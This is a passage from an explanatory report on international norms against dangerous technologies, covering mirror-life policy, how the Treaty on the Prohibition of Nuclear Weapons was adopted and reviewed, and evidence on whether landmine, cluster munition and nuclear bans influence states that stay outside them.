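The attempt to prevent mirror life is a purer case, because its supporters want nobody to create it. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural life almost always uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. It might evade immune systems, resist antibiotics and escape the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria, so it could infect people, animals and plants and spread with little to stop it.

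Some researchers began work on a mirror cell around 2018, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of those who had tried to create mirror life later decided against it and helped write the warning that 38 scientists from nine countries published in *Science* in December 2024. The group urged that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safety measures, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. The norm entrepreneurs therefore included people who might otherwise have broken the norm. The field was also small and lightly funded, as *Biological risk from the mirror world* points out, so these researchers had less to give up than a large industry would.

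Mirror life does not yet exist. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no known research group is trying to make it, although the European Union, the United States and China funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Glickstein and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, think scientists might create it in 10 to 30 years. WHO, in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), estimates that it will take at least a decade and sees few benefits. Mirror bacteria could manufacture mirror molecules for medicine, but chemists can probably make enough without them.

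On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms, as part of a wider policy on dangerous biological research. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy does not outlaw privately funded work, which would require further legislation. As of September no government had passed a law against mirror life research, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy.

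The *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, an international group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is drafting recommendations to governments. Its leaders include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute. Chinese participation matters because if only Western laboratories observed a norm against developing mirror life, the first mirror cell would just be made elsewhere.

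Campaigners have the most trouble deciding where to draw the line. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research*, written for the European Commission's ethics advisers, describes a continuum from mirror molecules in medicines, through mirror genomes and ribosomes, to whole organisms. Mirror molecules last longer in the body than natural ones, so drug developers have good reason to want them. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins in a cell, would make mirror proteins much easier to produce, but it would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. WHO says some scientists regard the mirror ribosome as a red line.

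A rule against finished mirror organisms is easy to state and almost everyone accepts it, but it leaves researchers free to do most of the work needed to make one. A rule against mirror ribosomes would stop them earlier but would also block some useful research. The American policy names only mirror organisms, though it requires an independent review of research that could lead to a prohibited result. Gérard Escher, an adviser to a Geneva science foundation, argues in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) for clear, narrow red lines over sweeping global rules. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* says international guardrails should be in place well before anyone can create the organism.

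In a commentary accompanying the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*, David Gillum, Arthur Daemmrich and Kathleen Vogel resist treating the matter as closed and propose treating mirror life as a "learning technology". But a society cannot safely learn by trial and error if the first error might be irreversible.

The norm looks strong so far, but no one can build a mirror cell today, so promising not to requires no sacrifice. A harder test will come if a company can make a mirror ribosome and expects to profit from it. The norm would also have to hold better than the one on gene editing did, because a single escaped mirror bacterium could be a catastrophe, whereas the scientist who violated the gene-editing norm in 2018 affected a few children.

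### What went with success

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and most of the nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. He identifies several features that seem to have helped: slow development, an uncertain payoff, nothing profitable to sell along the way, control by a single institution, and public dislike. He thinks AI mostly lacks these features. Mirror life is slow to develop and has an uncertain payoff, but mirror medicines could be profitable long before anyone makes a mirror cell.

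The weapons and medical cases suggest some further conditions. The people able to develop the technology expected to gain little from it or had a substitute. Campaigners could connect the new rule to an older one, as they did with gas and lasers, and could state plainly what the new rule prohibited. In some cases, outsiders could detect a violation, through inspections or because the violation produced a living child.

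The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a clear prohibition with an earlier precedent is not enough. The 1972 convention built on the 1925 Protocol, but it failed in the Soviet Union because its leaders thought the weapons valuable and could hide them. Detection alone cannot explain the successes, since nobody inspects for blinding lasers and a cloning laboratory would be easy to conceal. The best single predictor of success in these cases is how little the people who could build the technology wanted it.

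Price and Tannenwald reject the sceptical view that states ban only useless weapons, which would mean that stigma has no effect. Military establishments often judged chemical weapons useful, and the United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, where it would have been very effective and Japan could not have retaliated with gas. Stigma can also reduce demand for a technology. A young biologist who expects disgrace from making a mirror cell will probably choose another project, and after a few years there may be no group of experts whose careers depend on continuing the work. That effect should be strongest before anyone has the technology, which is a reason to start stigmatizing it early.

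The evidence for all this is thin. Maas lists about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more analysis. The list may be too short, as he argues, because people remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they abandoned. But it also leaves out technologies that people tried and failed to stop, so it cannot show how often restraint succeeds. Many entries have little to do with morality. Maas attributes some to cost or bureaucratic infighting, and only a few to treaties, public pressure or genuine concern about risk. Some of his explanations are also doubtful. He suggests that electric cars declined in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but the poor range of early batteries is at least as good an explanation.

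The six cases are chemical weapons, biological weapons, blinding lasers, cloning, gene editing and mirror life. All of them are famous because somebody achieved a ban or a public outcry, and the outcome for mirror life is still unknown. The four conditions drawn from these cases can combine in 16 ways, so six cases cannot show which conditions are necessary.

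## How was the 2017 ban treaty adopted without the nuclear-armed states?

The United States and Russia owned most of the world's chemical weapons, and both helped write the 1993 treaty that banned them. No nuclear-armed state would negotiate a similar ban on its nuclear weapons, so campaigners and governments without such weapons wrote one themselves. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). It entered into force on 22 January 2021.

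### The humanitarian argument

In 2010, diplomats discussed nuclear disarmament mainly in two forums, and a single government could block a decision in either. The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva, works by consensus and had negotiated no treaty since the 1996 ban on nuclear tests. Its members agreed on a programme of work in May 2009, but Pakistan then stopped them from carrying it out. The NPT review conferences also adopt their final documents by consensus.

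In *Bringing the era of nuclear weapons to an end*, a speech to diplomats in Geneva on 20 April 2010, Red Cross president Kellenberger (2010) said that the debate about nuclear weapons should not be based only on military doctrine and power politics. The Red Cross had just studied whether it or any other agency could help the victims of a nuclear attack, and had found little international capacity and no realistic plan to do so. Kellenberger also found it hard to see how any use of nuclear weapons could comply with the laws of war. The International Court of Justice had come close to that view in 1996, but could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. Kellenberger called for a binding treaty to prohibit and eliminate the weapons.

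The Red Cross had publicly hoped for a ban as early as September 1945. The point about medical help was more useful to campaigners than this long-standing request, because it did not depend on anyone's opinion of deterrence. A defence minister who believed that nuclear weapons keep the peace would still have to admit that no hospital system could treat the burns. The argument also gave every country a reason to take part, since radiation and damage to harvests would spread beyond the states at war.

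The NPT review conference opened the next month. In its final document (United Nations, 2010), the members expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". This statement is in the conclusions and recommendations, the only part of the document that had consensus, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016). All five recognised nuclear-armed states therefore accepted it.

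The five nuclear-armed members conceded little else. *Inhumanity of nuclear weapons is stated clearly in the Final Document* (Kanazaki, 2010) reported that each revision had weakened the plan for disarmament. The conference only took note of the UN Secretary-General's proposal to consider negotiating a full nuclear weapons convention. *NPT Review Conference 2010* (2017), by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, records campaigners' disappointment that members would not commit to starting work on one. The five probably thought the humanitarian sentence would have no consequences for them. Other governments quoted it back to them for the next seven years, much as activists had used American officials' professed concern about landmines.

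### ICAN and a ban without the owners

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) began in Australia in 2007. Its founders came from International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a federation of doctors' groups that had won the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize. They modelled ICAN on the landmine campaign, with a small central staff and many existing organisations working under one name. By late 2017 ICAN had 468 partner organisations in 101 countries.

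At first ICAN wanted a nuclear weapons convention, which would ban the weapons, set a timetable for dismantling them and require inspections. That treaty would be of little use without the nuclear-armed states, so they could prevent it by staying away. After 2010, campaigners increasingly favoured a shorter treaty that would prohibit nuclear weapons and leave most of the details of dismantling them for later. Governments without nuclear weapons could write this treaty on their own. The campaigner Rebecca Johnson wanted a process "open to all and blockable by none" (Johnson 2014, *Banning Nuclear Weapons*).

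Article 36, a British group within ICAN, also connected the new rule to older ones by pointing out that biological and chemical weapons were already illegal. Its *Historic movement begins towards ban on nuclear weapons* argues that a ban would put nuclear weapons on the same footing as the other weapons of mass destruction.

Shortly before the negotiations, Pretorius (2017) described the ban in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as a way to stigmatize nuclear weapons and so create the conditions for disarmament. Supporters did not expect the treaty to disarm anyone directly. She contrasted the ban with arms control, which reduces the dangers of nuclear weapons but accepts that they deter war. In her view, governments that rely on deterrence can never limit their nuclear weapons very far, because they must keep persuading their enemies that they might use them. She called stigmatizing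 the weapons political work and eliminating them technical work, and expected neither to be quick.

The campaign to ban landmines was an encouraging but imperfect precedent. It had also succeeded without the United States, but it had persuaded France and Britain to join, and most armies could manage without mines. The nuclear-armed states regarded their weapons as essential to their security, and none of them was likely to be persuaded in the same way.

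### Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

Norway held the first intergovernmental conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in Oslo on 4 and 5 March 2013. Norway belongs to NATO and relies on American nuclear protection, so opponents could not easily dismiss the meeting as the work of hostile or neutral states. The five recognised nuclear-armed states jointly boycotted it, according to *Civil Society Resolved to Ban Nukes* (Jaura, 2013). Delegations from 127 states attended, including India and Pakistan.

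The delegates heard from experts on medical care, the environment and economic development, but did not negotiate. At the end, Norway, the host, published a summary in its own name. Because Norway issued it alone, the summary committed no other government, and none could veto its wording, whereas any of them could have vetoed a sentence in an NPT document.

ICAN took part in the 2013 Oslo conference as the official partner for non-governmental groups. Reaching Critical Will's *Conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, Oslo 2013* reports that 450 people from 70 countries attended the forum ICAN held the weekend before. At the conference itself, according to ICAN's *Together we will make this world free of nuclear weapons* (2013), 50 ICAN delegates met government representatives, and ICAN could comment after every session. *Paving the way for an international ban on nuclear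 weapons*, by the campaign group Article 36, credits the conference with helping to shift discussion of nuclear weapons from national security and deterrence to unacceptable humanitarian harm.

Mexico held the second conference in Nayarit in February 2014, with 146 states, and Austria held the third in Vienna that December, with 158. The conclusions became bolder. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chair's summary Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2013) called it unlikely that anyone could help the victims adequately and said it might not be possible to create the means to do so. Mexico's summary of the *Second Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014) stated both points as certain. The evidence had changed little in the eleven months between them, so the stronger wording probably reflects Mexico's aims more than new findings.

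Norway's summary had not mentioned a treaty. Mexico's chair concluded that it was time to negotiate a legally binding instrument, and gave the campaigners' reasoning that in the past states had outlawed weapons before eliminating them. This is true of biological and chemical weapons, although the main owners of those weapons supported both treaties that outlawed possession.

The United States and Britain were the first recognised nuclear-armed states to attend one of the humanitarian conferences when they came to Vienna in 2014. Austria's *Vienna Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014) records a split among the delegations. Most wanted an agreed legal framework for elimination, and many of them supported a new treaty to prohibit the weapons. Others preferred to go step by step, starting with the entry into force of the test ban and a ban on producing fissile material,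 the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. They argued that disarmament had to take account of the security situation. Supporters of a ban answered that failure to agree on one step was no reason to avoid negotiating on another. This was a strong reply in 2014, because the test ban still needed ratification by the United States, China and others, and talks on fissile material had not begun.

### From a pledge to a mandate

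When the Vienna conference closed, Austria issued a separate pledge to work to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" nuclear weapons and to "fill the legal gap", meaning the absence of a general ban. It invited other governments to join, and the text became known as the Humanitarian Pledge. Some 107 states had endorsed it by the time the 2015 NPT conference failed in May, and 127 eventually did. Endorsing it did not bind a state to any particular treaty, so it was an easy first commitment, and the organisers could gauge from the endorsements how many votes to expect.

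Supporters of a ban turned to the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote and none has a veto. In December 2015 the Assembly set up a working group, open to all members, to discuss legal measures for disarmament. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from its 2016 meetings in Geneva. States that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection attended and argued for gradual steps. On the last day, 19 August, the chairman hoped to adopt the report without a vote, but Australia insisted on one. The group voted 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions, to recommend that the Assembly call a conference in 2017 to negotiate a ban.

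If all nine nuclear-armed states had voted against instead of boycotting, there would still have been a majority of 68 to 31. But by taking part, they might have persuaded some other governments to vote differently, or at least delayed the report.

Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the effort to turn the recommendation into a mandate. Before the vote, the United States sent its NATO allies a note urging them to vote no rather than abstain, and to stay out of any negotiations. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the mandate on 27 October 2016 by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. North Korea, which had tested a nuclear bomb seven weeks earlier, voted in favour, but this did not commit it to disarm. The full Assembly confirmed the mandate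 in December by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions.

The leading states contributed different strengths. South Africa had given up its own nuclear weapons, so it was asking others to do something it had done itself. Mexico had led the negotiation of Latin America's 1967 nuclear-weapon-free zone. Austria had written early drafts of the landmine treaty and knew how to negotiate without the great powers. Norway, the effort's first host, dropped out after a new government took office in October 2013, and it voted against the mandate in 2016. The effort continued because Mexico and Austria had already taken over.

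### The negotiation and the vote

The conference met in New York for one week in March 2017 and three weeks in June and July, under Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica. Its rules allowed two-thirds of the states present and voting to adopt a text if consensus failed. On the first morning Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, stood outside the hall with representatives of about 20 allies to explain why they would not take part. She said she wanted a world without nuclear weapons but "we have to be realistic".

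Red Cross lawyers, ICAN members and survivors of nuclear attacks and tests addressed the delegates at the conference. The delegates negotiated the treaty in four weeks, while governments spent more than a decade negotiating the chemical weapons convention. The conference went faster partly because none of the participating states would have to dismantle any weapons.

The Netherlands was the only NATO member that took part in the negotiations. Its parliament had pressed the government to attend after a citizens' petition for a national ban on nuclear weapons. On 7 July the Netherlands cast the only vote against the treaty, which it considered incompatible with its duties to NATO. Singapore abstained, and the 122 states that voted in favour were about 63 per cent of the UN's members.

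Governments began signing the treaty in September 2017. In October, the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave ICAN the Peace Prize for drawing attention to the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons and working for a treaty to ban them. The treaty took effect 90 days after its fiftieth ratification, which came from Honduras on 24 October 2020.

### What the treaty forbids

Under Article 1 of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), members may not "under any circumstances" develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons, give them to anyone, accept them, use them or threaten to use them. The article therefore covers both a norm against use and a norm against development.

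Two further clauses matter most to umbrella states. Treaty members may not allow another country to station nuclear weapons on their territory, so Germany, for instance, would have to send away the American bombs kept there. They also may not assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. Lawyers disagree about how far that clause reaches, but a government that asks an ally to defend it with nuclear weapons would struggle to show that it was not encouraging the ally to possess them. A country could join the treaty and stay in NATO only if it renounced that protection.

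Article 16 allows no reservations, so members cannot keep a right to retaliate, as many states did under the 1925 ban on poison gas. A member may still withdraw on a year's notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over. The drafters left out proposals to expressly forbid financing nuclear weapons or letting them pass through a country's waters and airspace.

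### What it leaves for later

The treaty's largest gap is verification. A nuclear-armed state can disarm before joining, as South Africa did before it joined the NPT, and then let an international authority confirm that its programme is gone. It can also join while it still has the weapons, but it must then take them off operational status at once and, within 60 days, submit a plan for destroying them, which it negotiates with the same authority. The treaty does not name that authority or describe how inspectors would count warheads or watch their destruction. It also left the deadlines to the first meeting of its members, held in Vienna in June 2022, which set a limit of ten years for destroying a country's own weapons and 90 days for removing another country's.

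Negotiators would have struggled to write more detailed verification rules in 2017. Inspectors have to confirm that a warhead is real without learning how to build one, and the nuclear-armed states, which know most about this problem, were absent. Leaving the details open also allows a nuclear-armed state to help shape them if it decides to join. Critics can fairly respond that a government would want to know how its rivals' disarmament would be checked before promising its own.

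Critics also objected that the treaty does not require states without nuclear weapons to accept the stricter inspection agreement that the IAEA developed after its inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme. These states must keep whatever inspection agreements they already have with the agency, and must accept at least its standard one. The NPT does not require the stricter agreement either, so the TPNW did not lower the standard, but its drafters did not take the opportunity to raise it.

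### Who has joined

The treaty had 75 members at the end of November 2026, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026), a UN News report. Together, these states make up just over half of the UN's membership. Members include South Africa, Kazakhstan, Austria, Mexico, Ireland and New Zealand. Brazil has signed but not ratified the treaty.

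None of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed the treaty. Neither has any other NATO country, nor Japan, South Korea or Australia, which Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists as under the American nuclear umbrella.

The treaty was adopted by 122 votes to 1, but fewer governments were ready to accept its obligations. Many states that voted for it have not joined. Sweden and Switzerland voted in favour but decided not to sign after studying the consequences, and Sweden has since joined NATO. Iran, Egypt and Saudi Arabia also voted in favour but never signed.

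Membership growth has also slowed. The first 50 ratifications took about three years, and the next 25 took six more. About 39 per cent of the world's states are now members, more than the one-third that Finnemore and Sikkink associated with norm cascades, but there is no sign of a cascade in these figures. This is probably because most governments that could easily join have done so, and many of the rest depend on a nuclear-armed ally or want to stay on good terms with a nuclear-armed state.

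### The first review conference

The treaty's members met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 to review it for the first time, with Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa presiding. The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. According to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, almost 150 countries took part, including members, signatories and 46 observers.

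*Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026) reports that the conference adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. In the declaration, members rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", as quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also expressed alarm at the modernisation of arsenals and called on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of the weapons as artificial intelligence enters their command systems. Consensus was much easier to reach than at the failed NPT conference in May, because no member of the TPNW has nuclear weapons and none can rely on an ally's without straining the treaty.

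Verification remained unresolved. In *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* ("From banning nuclear weapons to abolishing them"), the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026) reported progress in discussions on it, but no nuclear-armed state has ever submitted a plan for members to verify. The Arms Control Association, which supports the treaty's aims, told delegates in *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) that the TPNW had not put enough pressure on the nuclear-armed states to disarm.

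The members' most practical decision was to agree on a UN-managed programme that will match communities harmed by the use and testing of nuclear weapons with offers of help from governments and other donors. They postponed a decision on an international trust fund, though they promised to keep working towards one. The delay matters because Article 6 obliges each member to help the victims under its own jurisdiction and to clean up its own contaminated land. That puts much of the burden on countries such as Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested its bombs, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States tested theirs. A member that has tested nuclear weapons must help the countries it affected, but every state that has carried out a test is still outside the treaty.

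## Do weapon bans change the conduct of states that refuse to join?

The TPNW's supporters did not expect the nuclear-armed states to sign it soon, but hoped it would influence them by making nuclear weapons disgraceful to own. The older treaties against landmines and cluster munitions offer a test of that idea, because the United States, Russia and China also stayed out of them.

### How stigma could reach a non-party

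A treaty does not legally bind a state that has not joined it, so it can influence that state only through people. *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Sauer and Reveraert, 2018) describes several ways this could happen. Leaders may come to share the norm because they care how other countries see them. According to Archbishop Desmond Tutu, President de Klerk described giving up South Africa's bomb as part of its change from a pariah state to an accepted member of "the family of nations". Citizens may press leaders who have not accepted the norm. Banks and pension funds may stop financing the companies that make the weapons because their customers object or they fear for their reputations.

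A ban can also affect states that refuse to join through their allies. A government that joins may refuse to store the weapon for an ally that hasn't, or to help that ally use it. After Norway and Italy joined the mine ban, for instance, the United States removed the anti-personnel mines it had kept in both countries.

Diplomats usually speak of stigmatizing nuclear weapons rather than the states that own them. Sauer and Reveraert think this makes little sense, because the purpose of stigmatization is to change what those states do. They report that a senior representative of a nuclear-armed state preferred to stigmatize the weapons.

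### Accepting, rejecting and taking pride

A stigmatized state has some choice in how it responds, and Adler-Nissen illustrates three possibilities. West Germany accepted its stigma. In 1945 the Western Allies forbade their soldiers to socialise with Germans, and until June of that year soldiers could not even speak to German children. West German leaders sought acceptance from the countries that had condemned theirs, rather than friends among the other defeated countries. West Germany helped found the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 and joined NATO in 1955. By the end of the century, German politicians were arguing that the Nazi past gave their country a special duty to defend human rights, and Germany took part in NATO's 1999 operation in Kosovo.

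Austria rejected its stigma. When the far-right Freedom Party entered the government in 2000, other EU members imposed symbolic sanctions, and Belgium's foreign minister urged people not to go skiing there. Austrians agreed that Europe should be democratic, but replied that they had chosen the party in a free election, which was a European principle too. The sanctions ended within months, Austrians saw this as a victory, and their support for the EU fell. When the party did well again in 2017, hardly anyone abroad protested.

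Cuba's leaders took pride in the communism that the United States stigmatized. They presented it as proof of a better society, and so created what Adler-Nissen calls a "separate system of honor".

Adler-Nissen expects a state to accept a stigma only if it shares the norm behind it. Wealth and power also matter, since a poor country recovering from war may need foreign approval, while a very powerful one may feel able to ignore shaming. Both factors work against stigma in the nuclear case, because the owners include the world's strongest states and several treat the weapons as a mark of rank. Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, wrote in 2015 that Britain would become "a kind of military capon" without its nuclear submarines.

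Sauer and Reveraert find other defences in the nuclear case. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has the bomb, and European countries that host American bombs refuse to discuss them. India blames China and Pakistan for its arsenal, Pakistan blames India, and North Korea blames the United States. They also count the boycotts of the humanitarian conferences as a way of avoiding stigma, but this is less convincing, since a government may stay away simply because it opposes a conference's purpose.

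A strong state can withstand condemnation, as Russia did after it annexed Crimea in 2014. *When Stigmatization Fails* examines the attempt to stigmatize Russia as an aggressor. Diplomatic isolation and sanctions did not deter Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The article attributes this partly to Russia's defiance and partly to the weakness of the effort, since the accusing states struggled to stay united and to impose penalties severe enough to matter.

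### Landmines

The 1997 mine ban forbids its members to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines. It is the most promising place to look for an effect on states that have not joined, because campaigners and researchers have monitored those states closely since 1999 and most armies can manage without the weapon.

The trade in mines changed most. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), a de facto worldwide ban on transfers has existed since the mid-1990s, and the stigma helped create it. At least nine non-parties, including China, India, Russia and the United States, have at some time adopted formal moratoriums on exports. The treaty cannot have started all of this, because the American moratorium dates from October 1992, the month six organisations founded the campaign and five years before the treaty existed. Campaigning and the later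 treaty may have helped keep the American moratorium in place for 32 years.

More than 50 states have made anti-personnel mines, and as many as 40 have stopped, but 36 of those 40 joined the treaty, so they are evidence of its effect on members rather than outsiders. Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stopped without joining. Another 12 non-parties remain on the campaign's list of producers, although only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be making or developing mines now. Most non-parties that have made mines therefore appear to have stopped, at least for now, but some may have done so because they have enough in stock.

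Restraint can be selective, as in India, which has a moratorium on exporting mines but announced plans in 2020 to make more at home. Its army has since begun to receive an order of 700,000 mines of a new type. A mine can cost as little as three dollars, so India gave up little revenue by not exporting them, and its army kept the mines it wanted.

The treaty has had the least effect on governments that rely on mines in war. Myanmar's army has used them every year since the campaign began reporting in 1999. Russia has laid them extensively in Ukraine since 2022 and no longer even professes to respect the norm. In 2023 it became the first country to vote against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2024).

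### The United States and mines

For about thirty years the United States acted much like a member of the mine ban without joining it. Its only known use of anti-personnel mines between the 1991 Gulf War and 2024 was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. It made none after 1997, and in 2024 it was still among the three largest donors to mine clearance and help for victims.

In June 2022 the Biden administration also adopted the treaty's language, promising that, outside the Korean peninsula, it would not "assist, encourage, or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. A government indifferent to the norm would have had no reason to use those words. But the promise was only a policy, and the next president could withdraw it without anyone's approval. The campaign had already taken the United States off its list of producers in 2014 and put it back in 2020, after President Trump loosened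 the rules. It removed the United States again in 2022.

Biden broke the promise himself on 20 November 2024, when his administration announced that it would send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, whose troops were struggling to stop Russian infantry assaults. It announced a second transfer on 2 December. At least 29 countries and the EU expressed concern. Ukraine is a member of the treaty, which forbids it to accept mines, so the norm restrained neither the supplier nor the recipient.

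Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that the administration called the transfers a "limited exception" to its policy. By Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning, that phrase is evidence that the norm still existed. The next administration respected it much less. In a memo of 2 December 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the 2022 policy, allowed the United States to deploy mines anywhere in the world and let commanders decide when to use them. The memo still refers to "non-persistent" mines, which are designed to destroy or deactivate themselves. The treaty bans those too, but US policy still partly reflects the campaigners' objection to mines that kill children decades after a war.

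This history supports the modest claim that stigma helped restrain the United States, a powerful country outside the mine ban treaty, for decades when it had other weapons for the purpose and no urgent need for mines. The United States relaxed that restraint when an ally was losing ground, and later abandoned much of what remained under officials who did not share the norm.

### Cluster munitions

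Cluster munitions scatter small bombs, some of which fail to explode and lie on the ground much like mines. More than 100 states have joined the 2008 convention that bans cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine have not.

The United States used cluster munitions heavily in Iraq in 2003. After the convention opened for signature, the only known American use for well over a decade was a single strike in Yemen in 2009. Stigma also affected industry. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a shipment of cluster bombs to Saudi Arabia, which was dropping American ones on Yemen. A few months later Textron, the last American company still making them, announced that it would stop, citing falling orders and a political climate that made export approvals hard to get. ST Engineering, a state-linked company in Singapore, which also has not joined the convention, said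 in 2015 that it no longer made cluster munitions or anti-personnel mines. Norway's government pension fund had refused to invest in the company since 2002. A company with foreign shareholders and customers can therefore be easier to influence than its government, though falling orders may explain as much of Textron's decision as disapproval does.

The Pentagon never gave up its cluster munitions. In 2008 it promised that by the end of 2018 it would stop using those that left more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded, but it dropped that deadline in 2017 because it had no adequate replacement. In July 2023 Biden agreed to send some of the old cluster shells to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary artillery ammunition. He called the decision very difficult, and officials stressed that the shells had a failure rate of no more than 2.35 per cent. Britain, Canada and Spain distanced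 themselves from the transfer but did little more. The United States made at least six further transfers by October 2024, and Germany's membership of the convention did not prevent some of the shells from coming from an American depot there.

Other non-parties have been less hesitant to use cluster munitions. Syria's government used them for years in its civil war, Russia has used them throughout its invasion of Ukraine, and Iran fired missiles with cluster warheads at Israel in June 2025.

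### Members that left

In 2024 the ban began to weaken among members as well as non-parties. Lithuania's parliament voted that July to leave the cluster munitions convention. The government gave notice in September, and on 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to withdraw. Its ministers argued that Russia was using the weapons freely, that the war in Ukraine had shown them to be effective, and that Lithuania should not deny itself any means of defence. Its neighbours Latvia and Poland had never joined, nor had Estonia or Finland.

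The same five countries then left the mine ban. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased, and they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April, although he said his country faced no immediate military threat. The three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last on 20 February 2026. According to The Diplomatic Insight (2026), the treaty had 162 members in June 2026.

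The treaty does not let a country withdraw during a war, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The campaign considers this unlawful.

Military need only partly explains the withdrawals. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving the treaty, and their commander said far more efficient weapons were available. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that his country could defend itself without leaving. The Finnish forces wrote in 2022 that they did not regard anti-personnel mines as a critical capability. The governments may have had newer advice, and Finland kept its review secret. They may also have wanted to show Russia and their own voters that they would use every available means of defense.

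All five had condemned Russia for laying mines in Ukraine and voted for the yearly UN resolution. In Granovetter's model, their thresholds seem to have depended less on how many states obeyed the ban than on whether Russia did. A ban can therefore lose members if it fails to restrain a dangerous neighbour that has not joined.

Few governments penalised the states that withdrew. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines counted at least 22 member states that expressed concern, along with the African Group at the UN, but described the overall public reaction as relatively muted. Adler-Nissen's theory requires an audience willing to condemn the offender, but many in this audience sympathised with the states that withdrew.

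Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that new use, production and acquisition of mines contributed to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the highest total since 2020. The campaign counted at least 6,279 in 2024. These totals don't measure the treaty's influence on non-party states, because they include casualties from other explosives left over from war, and because improvised mines, which are mostly the work of armed groups, caused more casualties than any other type in 2024.

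### The nuclear ban and investors

By 2018 Sauer and Reveraert could name several investors that had decided to limit or end their investments in nuclear weapons. Norway's government fund had excluded Lockheed Martin, Safran and BWX Technologies. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in companies connected with nuclear weapons. Deutsche Bank tightened its rules that May, and in June the Belgian bank KBC decided to divest completely, citing the TPNW.

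KBC's decision is the best evidence of the treaty's influence, because the bank named the treaty as a reason. Norway's exclusions and some of the other decisions came from ethical rules older than the TPNW. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, found that the number of financial institutions with strict policies against nuclear weapons investment had already risen from 8 in 2014 to 18 in 2016. Over the same two years, the number it shamed for investing fell only from 411 to 390.

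A 2025 report by PAX and ICAN found 260 institutions with substantial investments in nuclear weapons producers, down from 287 a year earlier. But the value of their shares and bonds rose from about $477 billion to more than $500 billion. Much of the increase probably reflects rising share prices, and most of the companies also make aircraft, conventional missiles and other products. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that the companies are short of capital.

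### Allies as observers

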